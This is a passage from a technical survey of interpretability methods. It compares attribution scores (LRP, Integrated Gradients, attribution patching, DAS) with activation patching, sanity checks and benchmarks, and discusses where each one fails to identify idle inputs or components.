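| LRP, x₁x₂ first | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, x₂x₃ first | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value, baseline zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, baseline zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Both networks used each of the three inputs once. The scores differ only because the last factor to join passes through fewer steps. Unlike in the case of the two banks, the difference doesn't come from one network using something that the other ignored.

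One remedy is canonization, or rewriting a network into a standard form before scoring its inputs. A standard form that treated x₁x₂x₃ as one operation with three equal factors would give each input a score of 8. Canonization works for the merged layers of image classifiers, but according to *When LRP Diverges*, existing techniques do not cover the products and softmax steps in transformers.

The study also tested small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. These networks used linear attention, which has no softmax and multiplies three matrices, so the result is the same whichever pair is multiplied first. Two networks had the same weights but multiplied the matrices in different orders. Their scores under AttnLRP, the version of LRP that also passes relevance through the attention weights, had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out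 scores. Integrated Gradients gave both networks identical scores, as the axiom requires, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom and still be a poor guide to the effect of removing an input.

An ordinary transformer applies softmax between the two products, which prevents reordering, so the study could only suggest that the problem extends to such models. It did find a second source of error in them. On sentences from film reviews, AttnLRP's scores for the language model BERT had a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out. Holding the attention weights fixed raised it to 0.52. On longer reviews, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. One proposed explanation is that idle inputs receive credit. A head with no preference attends equally to every position, and passing relevance back through its softmax spreads credit evenly, even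 if removing any one position would change almost nothing.

Leave-one-out is itself a questionable standard, though. When the researchers deleted tokens in order of score, both versions of LRP separated important tokens from unimportant ones at least as well as leave-one-out did, and about twice as well on the longer reviews (6.4 and 6.8, against 3.1).

### Credit that the intervention creates

Internal interventions seem to offer a way to find the real route, but they can also open a new one. Researchers often patch only part of a component's activation, because a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of activations and not to any single neuron. If u is the activation on the current prompt, u′ is the activation on another prompt and v is a vector of length 1, patching along v gives

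u + (v·u′ − v·u) v.

Only the amount of activation along v takes its value from the other prompt.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows what can go wrong, using a network with one input x and three hidden values. The network sets h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so it returns x, which reaches the output only through h₃. The first hidden value, h₁, is causally disconnected, meaning that no change to it affects the output. The second, h₂, is dormant. Swapping in its value from another real input has no effect, because it is always 0, but setting it to a nonzero value would change the output.

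Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in values from a run with an input of 5:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the fifth row, the two runs differ along the patched direction only because h₁ differs. The patch writes half of that difference into h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and half into h₂, which does. Patching the two together therefore gives full credit to an unread value and an inactive one, although neither gets any credit when patched alone.

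The study found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task, where the model must determine whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the running total, and the name movers read it from layer 9 on. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP layer in layer 8, which lies between these heads and the name movers. The researchers searched that layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended.

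Patching along the direction that DAS found cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Such a layer has at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the output, because a matrix compresses its 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the weights can't be what makes such a direction work.

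For comparison, they ran DAS on the running total after layer 8, which every later step at that position must read. Patching along that direction cut the logit difference by 140.7%, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. Patching along only the part of the direction that the name movers read still cut it by 127.5%.

Dormant directions may also explain why edits to a model's facts succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's weight edits were nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction. Without the unread part of that direction, the interventions almost never produced the new fact.

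### Whether such directions are illusions

In their subspace study, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called these directions illusory. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the study's check, which removes the part of a direction that the output ignores, to h₃, the value that actually carries x. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so the check rejects the one direction that everyone accepts.

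That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output reaches 5 again. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because the toy network has only one output and the part of any direction that affects that output points the same way. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, although it is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs.

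Wu and colleagues also argue that the toy network copies its input in more than one way. The state's component along the halfway direction contributes x to the output, its component along the perpendicular direction in the plane of h₁ and h₂ contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. These add up to x, so the function is the same. The "illusory" direction is active in every run in these coordinates, and there is no reason in linear algebra to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

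The subspace study anticipates this objection and concedes that its labels for the toy network are artificial. It argues that a real model has internal structure, since attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs, and that the coordinates that would make the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix activations from several components. It also considers it unlikely that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. This argument is reasonable but rests on plausibility, and the counterweights in the previous section show that some cancellation does occur.

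The two groups are closer on the GPT-2 result. The MLP direction that cut the logit difference by 46.7% made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, got 4% for that layer and 70% for the running total, and concluded that the MLP layer contained hardly any information about name position. So both groups deny that the layer does this job, Wu and colleagues because their search found nothing there and the other group because it considers the direction illusory. Wu and colleagues add that the logit difference can fall a lot without changing the answer. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% and the answer stays the same. In the subspace study, the other group defends its measure by arguing that several parts usually share a job, and that three components that each contributed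 half of the shift would reliably change the answer.

### When a part does more than the whole

The direction found in the running total has a puzzling feature. It cut the logit difference by 140.7%, but patching the entire state at that point cut it by only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the change in the state between the two prompts, and w the gradient of the output metric with respect to the state. For small changes,

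effect of patching the whole state = w·Δ

effect of patching along v = (w·v)(v·Δ)

largest possible effect of one direction = ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|).

If the researcher splits the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together have the opposite effect. The formulas are exact in the toy network because it is linear. Patching the whole state raises the output by 4, while the best single direction raises it by 8.3, from 1 to 9.3, and the remaining directions together lower it by 4.3.

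The usual training objective for DAS rewards a larger effect, so it favours such directions. The researchers trained DAS on the last state before the output in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Patching the whole of that state has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction could do so, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3 depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the result was typically within 3% of that effect.

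In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In one example, the researchers patched a verb in a film review at layer 10 of a Qwen model. Whole-state patching produced 9% of the effect of replacing the review, and DAS produced 86%. Most of the difference disappeared when they held the model's attention weights at their original values, because the learned direction had made the last word attend more to the verb. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant effect. The median change at these sites was 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

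This affects published comparisons. CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts, uses the size of their effects, and DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. The study attributes this lead to the training objective and proposes a check in three steps:

1. Patch the whole state at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the prompt, and keep the larger effect.
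2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that effect, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

Researchers should also repeat the measurement with attention held fixed. The check needs at most five runs of the model per pair of prompts and no training. However, whole-state patching measures only a net effect, so two signals that cancel within one state would score zero even if later layers read both. The study acknowledges that its comparison does not settle whether a learned direction is an illusion. In the toy network, the disputed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the check would not flag it.

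### What would show that the model uses a part

Supporters of implementation invariance need no evidence about internal parts to score an input. For them, it is enough that changing the input would change the output. Researchers who study the route ask for more, and their standards give different results for the three directions:

| Standard | Halfway direction in the toy network | MLP direction in GPT-2 small | Direction in the running total of GPT-2 small |
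|---|---|---|---|
| *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*: real prompts vary the part that later steps read | Not met, since h₂ is always 0 | Not met, as the effect falls from 46.7% to 13.5% | Met, as 127.5% of 140.7% remains |
| Wu and colleagues: patching usually produces the predicted answer, including on new examples | Met | Not met (4%) | Largely met (70%) |
| *Whose Effect Is It?*: whole-state patching has the effect too | Met | Not met (46.7% against −8%) | Met, with an excess of 17 points |

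Wu and colleagues also require the hypothesis under test to be interesting. The subspace study's experiments on facts trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and they object that such a direction may carry only the answer to that pair. They want directions trained on many examples and tested on others. The subspace study proposes adding evidence from outside the patch, such as which components write to the direction. The components that wrote to its direction in the running total were the heads that earlier work had already identified.

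The standards disagree only about the toy network, over whether a value that never varies can belong to the route. For explaining a particular output, the subspace study has the better case if the hidden values are the right units, because h₂ was 0 in that run and contributed nothing. Someone who wants to know what a model could be made to do should still record the dormant direction, because an edit could activate it. *Whose Effect Is It?* leaves open whether prompts could also activate such directions. In the toy network they cannot, because every input leaves h₂ at 0, but nobody has established that the same is true of the 4,300 sites in real models.

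## How well the scores pick out idle inputs in tests

Anyone can check an attribution score by hand for a bank's rule or a network with three hidden values, but for a large model, nobody has a list of the inputs that mattered. Some researchers therefore prove limits for whole families of models. Others build networks in which certain inputs cannot matter, or compare fast scores with slower experiments on the same components.

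### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The best-known limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Complete scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which leaves no choice when there is only one feature. The score must be f(x) − f(x′), so it depends on the function at two points and ignores its shape everywhere else. Take x = 1 and a baseline of 0:

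| Function | Score of x | Output if x rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Rises |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | Falls |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
| −x up to 0.5, then x − 1 | 0 | Rises |

The first three functions get the same score although each responds differently to a change in x. In the last row, any small change to x changes the output, even though x looks idle. Each function could also be one term of a model with many features, and linearity would then require x to keep the same score.

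In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result. Suppose a user applies some rule to a feature's score to decide whether a model responds to changes in that feature near its actual value. If the rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model that responds, it is right at most 10% of the time for some model that does not. Ignoring the score and answering "it responds" at random 90% of the time would do equally well.

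The theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near x and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The proof constructs two models that differ in the way the user wants to detect but get the same score.

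This matters because people do treat low scores as evidence that an input is idle. Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who studied the eligibility criteria of cancer trials, took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference needs further support.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which trained networks need not match, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple curves, with one coefficient drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP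 and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The gradient still answers the question correctly for small enough changes, and most methods still correctly describe a linear model. Running the model many times also works. For ten features, a 5% change in their values, and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Integrated Gradients still guarantees that unread inputs score zero, and the theorem doesn't count against using a score to describe how the output came to differ from the baseline.

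*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when features are closely correlated. Training may then produce two equally good models, one relying on x₁ and the other on its near-copy x₂. A ranking that describes each model faithfully must put x₁ first for one and x₂ first for the other, so it can't also stay the same after retraining unless it leaves the pair unordered. The core proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. So if a feature's rank changes after retraining, the method may still be working correctly.

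### Randomised weights and labels

If an attribution score describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each method's map of the important pixels before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

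The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients, both changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map when the weights were random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in an image without using a model. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods that failed these tests had scored well on other measures of quality.

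Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs included, it dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, or by its distance from the baseline, so the shape of the image appears in the map whatever the weights are.

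An attribution map can correctly show a digit's outline even when the network is untrained. Against a black baseline, the black background of a white digit makes no difference to the output of any network, trained or untrained. The visible outline is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to recognise the digit.

Later work mostly agrees about which methods respond to random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested with an unmodified backward pass does. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP's map still showed a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, while the map from a modified version lost much of the bird's structure.

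Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A program that scrambled the network's weights into random-looking scores would pass both, because new weights would give new scores. The 2021 study also suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, which could change a map even if the original was wrong.

### Image regions that cannot affect the output

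A stricter test uses inputs that are idle because of how the network is set up. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and passed each through the network's image-processing layers separately. They gave each photograph its own classifier, so its score could not depend on the other three. In this setting, called DiFull, any credit given to the other three photographs is wrong. They measured the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter of the grid, which is 1 for a perfect method and ¼ for one that spreads credit evenly.

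The bottom-right photograph showed the same class of object as the top-left one. This tested whether a method highlights everything that looks like the class, including parts of the image the classifier never received.

Grad-CAM credited disconnected regions because it averages gradients over the whole image, which gives each feature map the same weight everywhere. Related methods had the same problem, except Layer-CAM, which skips the averaging. RISE, a removal method that hides random parts of the image and compares the outputs, also credited disconnected regions. A pixel that can't matter often appears in the same mask as one that does, and 1,000 masks did not separate them. Occluding one patch at a time avoided this, because covering a disconnected region doesn't change the output. All the methods based on backpropagation were nearly perfect, since the gradient for a disconnected region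 is zero.

The two kinds of test disagree sharply about some methods:

| Method | Map changes when the weights are random | Credits disconnected regions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | No |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The signs change, the outline stays | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes |

Guided Backpropagation reliably leaves out regions the network doesn't read, but its map shows almost nothing about what the network learned. Grad-CAM's map does reflect what the network learned but doesn't reliably leave out unread regions, so neither test is a general measure of quality.

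DiFull tests only unread inputs, the easiest of the four kinds of idle input to detect, and it can't test how a method divides credit within the correct photograph. When Rao and colleagues used an ordinary network, in which any photograph could affect any score, gradient methods gave nearly as much positive credit outside the correct photograph as inside it. Some of the credit outside may have been right, because two dogs of different breeds share features that the network could have used. Blurring the maps put much more of the credit inside the correct photograph in one network, but in DiFull it also spread some credit across the borders between photographs.

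Other researchers build the answer into the data, as Frye and colleagues did with artificial outliers and Yin and Neubig did with pronouns. This fixes which inputs predict the right answer, but a trained model may have learned to use something else. If a method misses those inputs, either the method is wrong or the model doesn't use them. DiFull avoids this ambiguity by changing the network itself.

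### How closely attribution patching matches activation patching

Inside a model, researchers can compare a fast score with a real experiment, activation patching. Attribution patching uses the gradient of the output metric F to estimate what happens when that experiment replaces a component's activation a with its value a′ from another prompt:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a.

Two forward runs and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. Patching takes a separate run for each neuron activation, and the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion of them on a 1,024-token prompt.

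The estimate is exact if F is a straight line between the two activations. Suppose instead that F = a(2 − a), and the patch changes a from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2, but the true effect is 1.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found this kind of overshoot in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Across all the model's connections, the attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the patching scores. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were typically about twice the real effects. In the outliers they examined, the curve between the two activations bent over, as in the example.

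The same study found that a ranking based on these estimates recovered known circuits better than the greedy search ACDC in most of its comparisons. The estimates can therefore give a useful ranking even when they get the sizes of effects wrong. But human researchers identified the known circuits and may have missed some connections, so a method would score lower for finding a real connection that they had not documented.

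Syed and colleagues also describe a case in which attribution patching gives every component a score of zero, so they all look idle. This happens when researchers use as their output metric the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The KL divergence has its minimum of zero on the unpatched run, so its gradient there is also zero.

### Components that the estimate misses

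In a search for idle components, the worst errors are false negatives, in which a real cause scores near zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two sources of these errors.

Saturated attention is one case where an estimate based on the slope can miss most of the effect of a change. When only one key (the vector that a position offers for a head to match) changes, the head's attention weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose z is 5 on the original prompt and −5 on the other one. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987. The slope at z = 5 is only 0.0066, so the estimated change is −10 × 0.0066, or −0.07, which is about 7% of the actual change.

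The remedy is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two forward runs. On the Pythia-12B model, it removed most of the false negatives among attention components.

The other source is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 2 to the metric directly but lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect. Counterweights make such near-cancellation likely. Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer keeps the direct and indirect parts from cancelling so closely.

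*When Attribution Patching Lies* adds the next term of the approximation, which accounts for curvature:

effect ≈ δ · ∂F/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. In the example F = a(2 − a), the second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 1² = −1 and the corrected estimate is 1, which is exact. For the saturated attention weight, the correction is about −0.33 and the total −0.39, still well short of −0.987. Splitting the patch into several small steps and correcting each one gets closer.

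The study measured errors on the five attention heads with the largest real effects in each task, as a percentage of the range of effects. These are four of its fourteen combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
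| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

One correction reduced the error in every combination of model and task except Pythia-410M on the name-choosing task, where the patch was too large for the approximation and the estimate overshot. On factual recall, the improvement was small in all the models, and errors usually stayed above 30% even after five steps.

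The study also found evidence that the error does not come mainly from curvature at the patched neuron. That curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network's response, and correcting with it gave errors above 750%. This suggests that repairs at one step, like recalculating the attention weights, leave much of the error in place, although the study did not test that repair directly.

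In GPT-2's name task, head 11 of layer 4, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have discarded it as idle. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Researchers can look for such cases by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off. The ratio is useful for checking whether a component is idle because it is high when the estimate is near zero but the curvature is noticeable.

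### Correcting many estimates from a few measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. They patch a small sample of neurons exactly, take the median error and add it to the estimates for the neurons they did not measure. They use the remaining computing time to check the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only for checks.

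This correction is useful for getting accurate effects on average. It is less useful for finding idle neurons, because it applies the same shift to every neuron, so one with no effect and a correct estimate of zero ends up with a nonzero score. Without the shift, the method already identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly.

Errors in the scores also recur from prompt to prompt. For factual recall, correcting each attention head's estimate by its average error on earlier prompts reduced the error in its estimated average effect by 75% to 79%. The same correction raised the error by 52% for one model on a task of choosing names. Zhang and colleagues attribute this increase to selection bias, because they had chosen to measure heads with large estimates.

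### Late layers by one measure, early layers by the other

The sharpest disagreement comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, so Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the score into each layer's direct contribution without using gradients. He then patched the same 64 attention and MLP layers, swapping their activations between a preferred and a rejected answer.

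The rank correlation between direct contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 in the Skywork reward model and −0.03 in another reward model, ArmoRM. For one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, the last MLP layer had the largest direct contribution, at 5.6 units of reward, but the late MLP layers had almost no patching effect. The first MLP layer had a patching effect of 30.3 but an unremarkable direct contribution.

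Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, because parallel paths can compensate for losing a late layer but not an early one. That cannot be the whole explanation for the last MLP layer, which has no later layer to compensate for it. If that layer added about the same amount of reward to both answers, swapping its activations would change little, and it would be shared background in the comparison. The early effects may also be inflated, because the two answers are different texts and swapping an early layer's activations at every position can give later layers a mixture of two unrelated sentences.

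The correlations come from one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact figures could easily change. Even so, a layer's direct contribution, which measures what the layer added to the final sum, does not by itself show whether the output depended on that layer.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A shared benchmark lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has twelve combinations of model and task for finding circuits, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the model's components. The benchmark keeps the top k and gives all the others their activations from a contrasting prompt. If LD(k) is the resulting logit difference, then

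faithfulness(k) = [LD(k) − LD(none)] / [LD(all) − LD(none)].

The main score is the area under this curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1.

In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution, a method by Arora and colleagues, led the official ranking with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The method learns its component scores by training. At each step, it draws a random number k, softly selects the k components with the highest scores, and blends the others towards their values from the contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the selected components do the task better. Because k varies, a single set of scores has to work for circuits of every size, with each smaller circuit nested inside the larger ones.

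A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the whole model did. That can only happen if the method leaves out components that push against the right answer. Those components also cause the model's output, so a method can score higher on this measure by leaving out some real causes.

Arora and colleagues point out further flaws in the measure. Most of the area comes from large circuits, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to reach 1 once every component is included. They therefore add a measure called compactness, which tracks how often the selected components favor the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, Matryoshka attribution was ahead of Integrated Gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component, so its lead was much less clear.

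They also argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method, because it ranks components instead of giving them scores that must add up, and because it trains directly on a stated goal, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. This is correct, but it does not prove that the ranking is reliable. The method also learns one ranking for a whole task, so a component that ranks high may still have been inactive on a particular prompt.

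### Why deletion tests cannot settle the matter

Most comparisons of input scores use deletion tests, in which the method ranks highest if deleting its top-ranked inputs lowers the output fastest. These include the comparisons that Liu and colleagues ran on Integrated Gradients and the published results for MExGen and AttriCoT.

This test counts an input as a cause if removing it changes the output, so it favours methods that use the same definition. It also shares the weaknesses of removal, including unnatural inputs and the need to choose a replacement. Suppose Alice's bank rejects her after checking only her gender, and the replacement values come from a man with good credit. Replacing her gender and credit one at a time gives outputs of 0 and then 1, whichever is replaced first. The test therefore gives the same score to a method that attributes the rejection to her gender and one that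 attributes it to her credit, which the bank never checked.

When inputs are redundant, the ranking that does best in a deletion test can depend on how many inputs the researcher deletes. Take f = max(x₁, x₂) + ½x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.5 and deleting an input sets it to a baseline of zero. The best single input to delete is x₃, which lowers the output to 1. The best pair is x₁ and x₂, which lowers it to 0.5, while deleting x₃ and either of the others lowers it only to 1. No single ranking is best for both one and two deletions, and the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and ½ do well only for one.

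These tests also concentrate on the highest-scoring inputs, which are the least likely to be idle. Some researchers instead remove the lowest-scoring inputs first and check that the output stays about the same. Kramár and colleagues apply a version of this to components inside models. They patch the components with the highest estimates one at a time, then patch random groups of the remaining ones together and use the results to bound how large a missed effect could be. A small change across many such groups is better evidence of idleness than a low score. But two components with opposite effects can cancel when they fall in the same group, and backup components can hide a real cause unless the group includes them too.
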